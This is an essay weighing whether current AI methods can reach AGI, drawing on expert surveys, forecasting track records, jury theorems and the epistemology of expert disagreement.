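The phrase "current AI approaches" is the hardest part of the question to interpret. In early 2025 it could have meant only training larger language models on more text. It could also have included reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and the training reinforces whatever worked. Some respondents may have counted tools such as calculators and proof checkers, or notes that the model saves and rereads as memory. The panel's own text supports both narrow and broad readings. Its chapter on reasoning lists "large reasoning models" among the efforts to fix the weaknesses of language models, but the criticisms that The Decoder summarizes describe such models as current systems with fundamental shortcomings.

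*Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (AI Impacts, 2019) defines current methods much more broadly, as all techniques already known, without any "qualitatively new ideas". AI Impacts admitted that this definition was not precise. It named reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, among the dominant methods in 2019. By that definition, a reasoning model is a new combination of old techniques, so its successes count as successes for current methods. Someone who counts only larger models and more data as current methods would credit many of the same successes to a new idea.

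The meaning of "current" also changes as companies adopt new techniques. A sceptic could therefore answer "unlikely" every year, be right each time about that year's methods, and still see AGI built with methods that everyone by then calls current.

### How the press changed the question

In March 2025, Fortune accurately reported the result as doubt that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Headlines in The Decoder and Live Science (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*) narrowed it to language models. Current approaches also include models trained on images and video, and robots that learn by trial and error. Many researchers who doubt that text is enough have more hope for those, so doubting all current approaches is a stronger position than doubting language models alone.

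Live Science and TechSpot both applied the 76% to all 475 participants. TechSpot also described the question as one about adding computing power and data to current models. This natural reading leaves out reasoning training, which the survey's wording did not clearly exclude.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described the question as whether neural networks alone would be enough. It then cited a different survey result, about symbolic AI (programs that follow explicit rules and logic). Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning requires at least 50% symbolic techniques, and 24.8% thought it requires at least 75%.

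"50% symbolic" is hard to define. When an AI system writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a neural network finds the argument and a symbolic program checks every line. Such a system is almost entirely a neural network if measured by computing power, but it might be half symbolic if measured by how much the result depends on each part. A researcher who answered 50% could therefore regard the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 as support for symbolic methods, while a believer in scaling could regard them as support for scaling.

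Live Science's "dead end" is much stronger than "unlikely", and so is Gizmodo's statement that researchers think the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way. In its chapter on embodied AI, the panel found "no intrinsic obstacles" to building intelligent robots with human-level performance, and suggested that some or even most of the building blocks might already exist. A reader could easily conclude nearly the opposite from the headlines, that experts consider AGI impossible. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, which they would have had little reason to care about if they thought AGI was impossible.

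### The Cybernews survey is not a second point on a trend

Cybernews ran its survey online from 1 to 9 October 2026, about 20 months after the AAAI survey. In it, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so the share of doubters seems to have dropped from the AAAI survey's 76%.

But Cybernews also offered a middle answer, that current methods might be enough, and because 26.2% chose it, the two surveys can't be compared. A person can think that current methods might work and still consider it unlikely. If everyone who chose the middle answer would have answered "unlikely" to AAAI's question, the share of doubters in 2026 was 78.6%, and if none of them would have, it was 52.4%. The share could therefore have fallen by 24 percentage points or risen slightly between the surveys. With only 103 respondents, chance alone could also move the 52.4% by almost ten points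 in either direction.

The two questions also set different standards. Someone who expects AGI to come from many modest improvements in memory, training and tools may doubt that scaling is enough without thinking a fundamental breakthrough is necessary. This person would count as a doubter under AAAI's question but might not under the Cybernews question, so the two surveys could get different results even from the same people.

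The AAAI and Cybernews surveys reached different groups of people. North Americans made up 53% of AAAI's participants but 21.4% of Cybernews's, according to Playtech, while Europeans made up 19% and 43.7%. Cybernews also defined AGI, and its definition was modest enough that 22.3% of its participants thought AGI already existed.

This last figure suggests that some respondents did not take "current methods" literally. It represents 23 people, but only 20 said current methods are enough. So at least three people thought AGI already existed but were not sure existing methods could produce it. They may have answered carelessly, or they may have counted a recent advance as a breakthrough beyond current methods.

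Experts' answers to such questions are sensitive to wording, as shown by the 56-year difference between answers to two versions of AI Impacts' question. To establish a trend, surveys would need to ask similar people the same question, with a fixed list of methods that count as current.

### The doubters' case

One of the oldest objections to neural networks is that they generalize badly. In the late 1990s Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave them odd numbers, they still put a 0 at the end. A person would have inferred the rule "copy what you see", but no training example had a 1 in the last place, so training had never set up the connections for producing one there. Marcus has argued ever since that networks are reliable close to their training examples and unreliable further away. On this view, more data widens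 the range of cases that networks handle reliably, but they remain unreliable outside it.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organize the AAAI report, has a related objection. He told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, which pass information through a fixed series of steps. He argues that such a circuit must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and that it ends up working like a "glorified lookup table" with gaps. His example is Go, in which ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman programs. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by slowly encircling its stones, a danger that a beginner would have seen but the program failed to counter.

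Russell's objection applies less to reasoning models, because the number of steps they take isn't fixed. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a model takes more steps when it writes more. But the Go program could also look many moves ahead, and it still lost. Extra steps don't help much if the system misjudges the situation at every step.

Other objections concern what happens after training. A typical language model's connections stay the same after release. After a year of work for one company, it may have a large collection of notes, but it has not become more skilled in the way an employee would. The criticisms in The Decoder's summary of the AAAI report include the inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for particular events. Hassabis named much the same gaps in January 2026. Developers have responded with better notes and longer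 inputs, and a test could settle whether these can replace learning.

The AAAI report also argues, in its chapter on embodied AI, that passive systems typically learn correlations, while a system that acts in the world can test causes. For example, a system that only observes can learn that a falling barometer precedes a storm, but moving the needle by hand would help it find out that the barometer doesn't cause the storm. The panel added that this doesn't strictly require a physical body. An AI agent that changes one line of a program and runs it again is doing an experiment, so the objection applies more to pure text prediction than to the agents that companies now train.

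LeCun's position is the most absolute. In January 2026 he said that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence and that AI needs a completely different approach, as Fortune reported. One of his arguments, from 2023, is mathematical. If a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake with each word, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that an answer of n words is free of them is:

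(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model makes one mistake per thousand words on average, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-word answer has less than a 0.01% chance. The formula is right, but it assumes that a model can never notice and fix a mistake. The AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for 88 hours, and they would have had almost no chance of succeeding if they couldn't correct their errors. In mathematics, though, a computer can check the result. LeCun's argument is stronger for work where errors go unnoticed until much later, such as running a company.

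### The case for current methods

People who expect current methods to succeed rely mainly on past progress. Russell told Live Science in early 2025 that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". The same article described benchmark scores as levelling off and noted that OpenAI's rumored GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 24% at the end of 2024 to 94% in September 2026, so anyone who stopped expecting progress because of the supposed plateau was badly wrong.

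Russell may still have been right about the kind of scaling he had in mind. Much of the later progress came from reasoning training, and less from making models larger. Even Sutskever, an early believer in scaling, said in November 2025 that the "age of scaling" was giving way to an "age of research". So the events of 2025 and 2026 count heavily against the doubters if reasoning training qualifies as a current method, and much less if it doesn't.

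The believers also argue that earlier lists of missing abilities have kept getting shorter. Language models once could not do arithmetic, then could not solve Olympiad problems, then could not do original research in mathematics. Each time, the same basic design was enough, with more computing power and some additions. But that trend could stop at the next ability on the list. A model can practise mathematics without outside data, as Schmidt pointed out, but it gets instant feedback much less often when learning continually on the job.

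Live Science also mentioned that human-written text may run out by the end of the decade and that training on AI-written text can make models worse. Training on problems with checkable answers avoids part of this difficulty, since a proof checker can reject bad examples. Another reason for doubt, according to the article, was that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched expensive models at a fraction of the cost. This is weak evidence against scaling, because cheaper training also lets a company with a large budget train a more capable model.

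Few company leaders say plainly that current methods are enough. Altman came close in January 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in a report by the investment firm Bond). His claim is about methods and gives no date.

The two most recent forecasts from Google DeepMind give dates for AGI without claiming that current methods are sufficient to reach it. In January 2026 Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. By October he expected it within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal (October 2026). In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Hassabis could expect AGI by 2029 and still believe, as he did in January, that it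 may take another breakthrough or two. He would then agree with the AAAI majority about current methods and with the optimists about timing.

Legg's date leaves less room for this, because 2028 was 13 months away at the end of November 2026. A company needs time to invent a technique, test it and train a large system with it, so a 65% chance before 2028 makes sense only if someone already has most of what is needed, perhaps unpublished.

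Hassabis has also proposed a test that bears directly on Marcus's objection. A system would be trained only on what people knew in 1911, to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system that passed would have gone well beyond its training examples. But far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a failure might show only that the system had too little data.

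A third possibility is that current methods could produce AGI indirectly, by doing the AI research that finds the missing breakthrough, which would make the dispute less important. Cybernews asked about AI that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Of the respondents, 26.2% thought this ability already existed and another 21.4% expected it within two years.

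### What each side has to gain

Russell thinks that AI companies have invested too much to admit a mistake. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, similarly told Fortune that the companies' big investments "have to pay off". Some academics also see the companies' warnings about AGI's dangers as a way to attract attention. Hassabis and Legg work for Google, which profits if customers and investors expect rapid progress.

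The doubters also have interests at stake. The AAAI report notes that the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop, and raises the question of whether academic researchers need much larger computing budgets. Universities have little to contribute to AGI if scaling is enough, but a central role and a good argument for funding if it takes new ideas. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is developing his alternative to language models. Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, works at IBM, which sells smaller models to businesses. She says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks", and reasoning is one of her research subjects.

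Such interests can affect a survey's result without anyone being dishonest, because people choose jobs that fit their beliefs. A researcher who expects scaling to work has a strong reason to join a company with enough computing power to try it. The 19% of AAAI's participants who worked in corporate research could make up most of the 24% who did not doubt scaling. A breakdown of the answers by employer would show whether they do.

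Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more attention. Hassabis's remark in January that AGI was nowhere near did nothing to help Google's AI business, so he probably believed it. His later, revised forecast is somewhat weaker evidence of what he believes because it suits his employer better.

### Three forecasts that could settle it

Scoring the AAAI question requires definitions of "AGI" and "known techniques". The LEAP survey's definition of AGI is a good choice because it specifies the occupations, the standard of performance and the maximum cost. "Known techniques" can mean everything researchers had described publicly before 1 January 2027, including reasoning training, tools and saved notes. Larger models and new combinations of these techniques would count as known, but a new way of learning would not.

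Someone also has to judge borderline cases. Believers and doubters could each name two judges, who would then choose a fifth. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so the judges would need confidential access to the details of any system that might qualify. If the developer refused, the second of these questions might never resolve:

1. Will AGI exist by the end of 2030, whatever the method?
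2. Will AGI that uses only known techniques exist by the end of 2030?
3. By the end of 2027, will an AI system that uses only known techniques learn an unfamiliar office job as well as newly hired professionals do?

For the third question, the judges would give the system and a group of new employees the same work for 20 days, using private material that no model has trained on. The system would pass if its error rate fell by at least as much as the median employee's and ended no higher than that employee's. It could keep notes and update its own connections, but its developers could not retrain it.

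The table shows roughly what three positions imply. The percentages are illustrations and not anyone's published forecasts.

| Position | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2030 with known techniques | Learns a job by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is far off and needs new ideas | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| AGI is close but needs a breakthrough | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| AGI is close and known techniques are enough | 75% | 65% | 85% |

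Marcus and LeCun should give answers like those in the first row, unless they expect their preferred alternatives to succeed very soon. Hassabis belongs in the second row if he still thinks a breakthrough is needed, and Altman's 2025 statement fits the third. LEAP's experts should answer well below 20% on the first question, since their answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039.

The second event can't happen without the first, so its probability can't be higher. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that known techniques are enough if AGI arrives by 2030. This is 20% in the first row, 29% in the second and 87% in the third. The first two positions are therefore fairly close on methods but far apart on dates, a difference that answers to AAAI's question could not show.

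These are the average Brier scores for the first two questions under each possible outcome:

| Position | No AGI by 2030 | AGI, but only with a new technique | AGI with known techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far off, needs new ideas | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Close, needs a breakthrough | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Close, known techniques are enough | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Each position does best under a different outcome. If AGI arrives through a new technique, people who thought it was far off will be right about the methods, but their strong confidence about the date will make them score worse than people who believed in known techniques.

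The third question would provide evidence three years earlier. Both the AAAI panel and Hassabis have continual learning on their lists, so the doubters could not easily dismiss a success as irrelevant. Legg should give a success a probability near 65% if his "Minimal AGI" includes the ability to learn an ordinary job and doesn't depend on techniques that are still secret. With the percentages in the table, a success would favor the third position over the first by 8.5 to 1, and a failure would favor the first over the third by 6 to 1.

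## When agreement among experts is strong evidence

Nobody can score such forecasts before the end of 2027. Until then, a reader has to judge the sceptical majority by how well other groups of forecasters did and how similar those groups' situations were to the majority's.

### The cases compared

| Case | Horizon | Feedback | Independence | Track record used? | Clear question? | Combined forecast |
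|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's political experts | Mostly 1 to 5 years | Little | Answered alone, often from the same news | No | Yes | Beat most individual members |
| Good Judgment tournament | Days to about a year | Frequent scores | Some alone, some in teams | Yes | Yes | Won every year |
| AI Impacts surveys | Years to over a century | Almost none | Answer alone, share evidence and wording | No | Partly | Mixed on narrow tasks, unknown on human-level AI |
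| XPT and LEAP, on AI | Months to decades | Slow in XPT, faster in LEAP | XPT members debated, LEAP's answer separately | Only to choose superforecasters | Mostly | Usually too low |
| AI Digest survey | One year | Within a year | Answered alone | No | Yes | Close on most benchmarks, too low on revenue |
| Past disputes in AI | Years to decades | Slow | Unknown | No | Rarely | Mostly none, since few people polled experts |
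| AAAI survey | No date | None | Answered alone, share evidence | No | No | Impossible to score |

Good Judgment had the most favorable conditions and the best results, but it had all its advantages at once, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered most. The contests on AI help a little. AI Digest's participants weren't selected for accuracy, but their forecasts were close on most benchmarks. They had exact questions, a one-year horizon and a recent trend to extend, as well as some luck. XPT's superforecasters had excellent records in world politics but badly underestimated AI progress. A good record on one subject may therefore be less useful than a clear question with a horizon short enough for people to see where things are heading.

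Long-range forecasts can be good. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study did well without feedback along the way, but they were predicting who would build a device that already existed.

The AAAI survey has almost none of these advantages. Most of its respondents may still be right, but the success of Good Judgment's combined forecasts isn't evidence that they are.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

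The usual mathematical argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published it in 1785. His theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, and makes two assumptions about the voters. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above 50%. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't change the chance that another is. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is:

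P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, the probability that a majority is right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%. With 11 voters it is 75%, and with 101 it is 98%. As the group grows, the probability approaches 100%.

The theorem gives an absurd result when applied to the AAAI survey. Suppose about 200 respondents doubted scaling and 60 did not, and each independently had a 55% chance of being right. Each vote in the majority's lead would then multiply the odds that the majority was right by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A lead of 140 votes would make those odds more than a trillion to one. No poll about the future of a technology deserves that much confidence, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

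The assumption that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong can fail even for real experts. People who are usually right about their field may usually be wrong about one kind of question, such as how soon AI will solve famous mathematical problems. If each of 101 independent voters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure.

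### How separate answers can share a mistake

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. Voters who don't influence each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot, noisy room. AI researchers around the world read many of the same papers, use the same benchmarks and know the same history of failed promises.

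Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors, and the members of many expert panels, normally judge the same body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads most of them.

Suppose the published evidence about scaling supports the right answer 80% of the time. When it does, each researcher has a 65% chance of reaching that answer, and when it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. A single researcher is then right 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59% of the time. A majority of 475 researchers is almost certain to be right when the evidence is good and almost certain to be wrong when it is misleading, so it is right 80% of the time, and polling a million researchers would not raise that figure.

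The theorem still fails if it is applied separately to the good and the misleading evidence. The researchers' remaining mistakes are independent in each case, but p is only 35% when the evidence misleads, which violates the other assumption, that p is above 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension. The more shared causes an analyst holds fixed to make the voters independent, the more likely it is that most voters go wrong in some of the resulting situations.

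### The effective number of opinions

For numerical forecasts, a simple formula shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose n people's errors all have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average forecast is then:

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m independent people, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be as accurate as the whole group:

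m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In this model, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from causes common to everyone. If ρ is 0.05, 95% of the variance is specific to each person and averages out in a large group, but the shared 5% remains however large the group is.

| People surveyed | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 475 (AAAI) | 475 | 83 | 19 | 3.3 |
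| 1,580 (AI Impacts, 2024 round) | 1,580 | 94 | 20 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer. So it hardly matters whether all 475 AAAI participants rated scaling or only about 260 did. A group of 20 people with very different evidence and a correlation of 0.05 would count as about ten independent opinions, three times as many as 475 people with a correlation of 0.3.

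The formula applies to averages of numbers, so it applies only loosely to a vote between "likely" and "unlikely". But small correlations matter for votes too. In the example with misleading evidence, the correlation between two researchers' being right is only about 0.06, yet it keeps any majority from being right more than 80% of the time.

Nobody knows ρ for AI researchers. A single survey shows how much the respondents differ from each other, but not how far the whole group is from the truth. Estimating ρ would require the same people's forecasts on many different questions that have resolved, which LEAP may eventually provide. For now, the evidence suggests that the correlation isn't negligible, since most forecasters in several contests underestimated AI, and changing a question's wording shifts AI Impacts respondents' answers in the same direction.

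### Goldman's five tests

Counting how many experts hold each view is only one way to choose between them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who can't judge technical claims can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He suggests looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

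A novice who can't check an argument can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because they can come from practice in debating. In the dispute about scaling, both sides still have replies. For instance, believers in scaling have an answer to LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, and doubters can still raise the problem of learning on the job.

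Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since the people who award a degree certify that the candidate has learned what they consider fundamental. If a whole field is mistaken about something, its degrees won't reveal the mistake. Credentials also don't settle the argument about scaling, because both sides include eminent researchers.

Experts' interests are often easier for a novice to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. If only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, the novice should prefer the other. Company staff and academics both have something to gain from their views on scaling, so this test doesn't clearly favor either. Goldman considers a bias that affects a whole field more serious, since a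 novice can't detect it by asking more people in that field.

Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. A novice can't predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Similarly, people with no training in AI can now check who expected it to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The optimists have the better track record on recent progress, though mostly on questions that depended on the same few advances.

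### When another vote adds nothing

Goldman's argument about numbers begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. To show why, Goldman compares how likely the opinions are if a claim H is true and if it is false. If X and Y both believe H, the odds of H change by the factor:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)]

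The first ratio is the evidence from X, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y might have noticed if X were wrong. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, the second ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing, even if Y agrees only 80% or 40% of the time.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett uses two characters, Beth and Chad, to argue that another person's agreement counts for less the more predictable it was. Suppose Beth gets yes-or-no exam questions right five times out of six. She answers one, and Chad then gives the same answer. If he copied it blindly, the chance that it is right stays at 83%. If he copied it but would have caught half of Beth's mistakes, the chance rises to 91%. If he worked independently and is as good as Beth, it rises to 96%.

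Barnett shows that people's judgments can depend on each other even when nobody copies anyone else. Suppose one person determines the sex of chicks from their head movements and a million others do it from their walk. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. If the million say "male" and the one says "female", the chick is equally likely to be either, because the million all use the same method. Similarly, a thousand researchers who expect AGI because of the same scaling graph may provide little more evidence than one, and so may a thousand who doubt it because earlier AI methods stalled.

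Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He also rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that a novice with no information should assume experts are independent. Goldman replies that people in one field are very often influenced by the same third person.

### Coady's reply

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) rejects the principle that opinions which aren't independent add no evidence, and gives a qualified defense of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his argument with the example of people who repeat a weather forecaster's predictions. These people may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters. Their agreement is then evidence that the forecaster is reliable, even though they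 know nothing more about tomorrow's weather.

This is a good objection to ignoring followers completely. A robotics researcher who doubts scaling because several leading language researchers do has probably read their work and formed an opinion of their judgement. But the evidence comes from that opinion, as Barnett points out in a similar case. If Chad checked that Beth was reliable and then missed the exam, his approval would support her answer just as much as if he had copied it. The robotics researcher's vote should therefore count as a reference for the language researchers, not as another independent judgement about scaling.

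Coady himself sees some truth in Goldman's principle and illustrates it with information cascades. Suppose people choose between A and B one after another, and each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. Everyone can see the earlier choices but not the clues. If the first two people choose A, the third should choose A even if her own clue favors B, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. A thousand people may therefore agree based on only two clues. When the first two agree, there is a 20% chance that both are wrong. If all thousand had announced their clues instead, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

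Nobody has measured how many AI researchers formed their view of scaling by examining the evidence and how many adopted it from colleagues, though a survey could ask them. Respondents who had changed their minds after their own experiments would deserve more weight than those who had mainly followed the debate.

### How far a sceptical majority should move a reader

Bayes' theorem combines these considerations into one calculation. Suppose a reader begins with even odds that current methods suffice for AGI, then learns that most researchers are sceptical. To update those odds, the reader needs to estimate how likely such a majority would be if current methods do suffice, and how likely it would be if they don't.

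Say the chances are 65% and 95%. The new probability that current methods suffice is:

(0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 41%

The sceptical majority hardly changes the reader's mind, because it would probably have existed whether or not current methods suffice. If such a majority would appear only 20% of the time when current methods do suffice, the same calculation gives 17%. The table also shows results for readers who begin with other views.

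| Probability before the survey | If the chances are 65% and 95% | If the chances are 20% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% |
| 80% | 73% | 46% |

The weight the majority view deserves depends mainly on how often researchers would doubt a method that will work. There are reasons to think this would happen often. Most of the AAAI respondents worked at universities and had not seen companies' unpublished results. AI's long history of broken promises has made researchers cautious, and experts in recent contests usually underestimated progress. But researchers know these systems well and have several different objections to scaling, and if current methods were going to suffice, more of them might have noticed.

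A reader should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who starts at 20% because of Marcus's and Russell's arguments has already counted part of what convinced the majority. For that reader, the survey adds only the fact that many other experts found such arguments persuasive.

### What a minority may know

A minority deserves extra weight if it has evidence that the majority lacks. Staff at the leading AI companies see results months before anyone else. Before September 8, 2026, for example, people at OpenAI could know that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, while outside experts were still estimating when AI might do so.

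Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance of finding a confident minority at these companies if current methods suffice, and a 60% chance if they don't, since such companies attract believers anyway. Adding this to the earlier calculation would raise 41% to 51%, and 17% to 24%. This assumes that the minority's confidence and the majority's doubt are independent evidence, which is only partly true.

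Companies' secret results don't stay secret for long. If staff were confident three years ago because of unpublished experiments, those experiments, or the products that came from them, are probably public by now, and outsiders can see whether they were as impressive as the staff implied. Private evidence is therefore a better reason to trust insiders about next year's models than about whether current methods will eventually reach AGI.

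LEAP's results also suggest that secret information doesn't give people in industry a large advantage. Its industry panelists gave much the same forecasts as its academics, though few of the industry panelists may have access to the most advanced unreleased systems. People at one company also share evidence, incentives and colleagues, so their errors may be even more correlated than those of the majority.

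### Surprisingly popular answers

A survey can sometimes detect a better-informed minority without knowing who belongs to it. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no mostly knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. More people said no than the group had predicted, so the correct answer, "no", was the surprisingly popular one.

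Suppose people know that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't, but they don't know which is true. Their predictions will fall between 60% and 90%. If the actual share is 60%, it is below the average prediction, which suggests the answer is "no" even though most people said "yes". Weighting the votes by confidence can't reliably identify the right answer, because, as Prelec and colleagues prove, two questions can produce identical votes and confidence but have opposite answers, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

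On 490 items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on questions about US state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting.

The test on art prices is the closest to the problem of shared assumptions. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that fact once for each person who relies on it. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. A vote among AI researchers could have the same kind of bias if they all start from the knowledge that past claims about AGI failed.

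But some participants could already know the answers to these questions, whereas nobody yet knows whether scaling leads to AGI. Prelec and colleagues say that their method finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. Participants can also manipulate the result by lying about how they expect others to answer. In an early test on real forecasts, Lee, Danileiko and Vi used the method to predict American football games. They later found a coding error that affected the method's accuracy figures for the most knowledgeable participants, and published corrected results in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”*.

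In the 2022 survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, respondents guessed that 47% would believe in scaling, but only 17% did. Scepticism was more common than they expected, so the "surprisingly popular" method would have sided with the sceptical majority. Whether the majority was right depends partly on whether reasoning training counts as scaling. Respondents may also have overestimated the number of believers because a few believers were very vocal. If the people with the best evidence work at companies and don't answer the survey, no way of counting the answers will reflect their views.

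### What to believe and what to prepare for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement distinguishes disagreements about what to believe from disagreements about what to do. Whether people agree on a probability does not determine whether they choose the same action.

Suppose, for simplicity, that AGI will arrive soon if current methods suffice and not otherwise. A government can prepare at a cost C, which would save it a loss L if AGI does arrive soon. Preparing is worthwhile on average if the probability p satisfies:

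p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the government should prepare whenever the probability is above 5%. It doesn't need to decide between the 41% and the 17% in the earlier example, because both are high enough. If the loss is only three times the cost, the threshold is 33%, so the government should prepare if the probability is 41% but not if it is 17%. Further research into who is right is most valuable in cases like this.

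None of this makes AGI more likely. An official can think the majority is probably right about scaling and still spend money in case it is wrong, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. But the official needs a defensible probability. Otherwise, a large enough imagined loss could justify any expense.

Preparation can also do harm, as it would have if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. Measures that are hard to reverse require a higher probability that the predicted development will happen than measures that would be useful anyway, such as better security at AI companies.

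Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with the scenarios that defense planners study. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The RAND review recommends basing each measure on the evidence relevant to it. Help for workers, for example, can follow observed job losses, while security measures respond to what AI systems can do. The review also recommends naming in advance the events that should make a government reconsider its plans. Its examples include AI that completes weeks-long software projects on its own and AI that does more than half of AI research. Believers and doubters could agree on such a list today, since each side expects what happens to prove it right.
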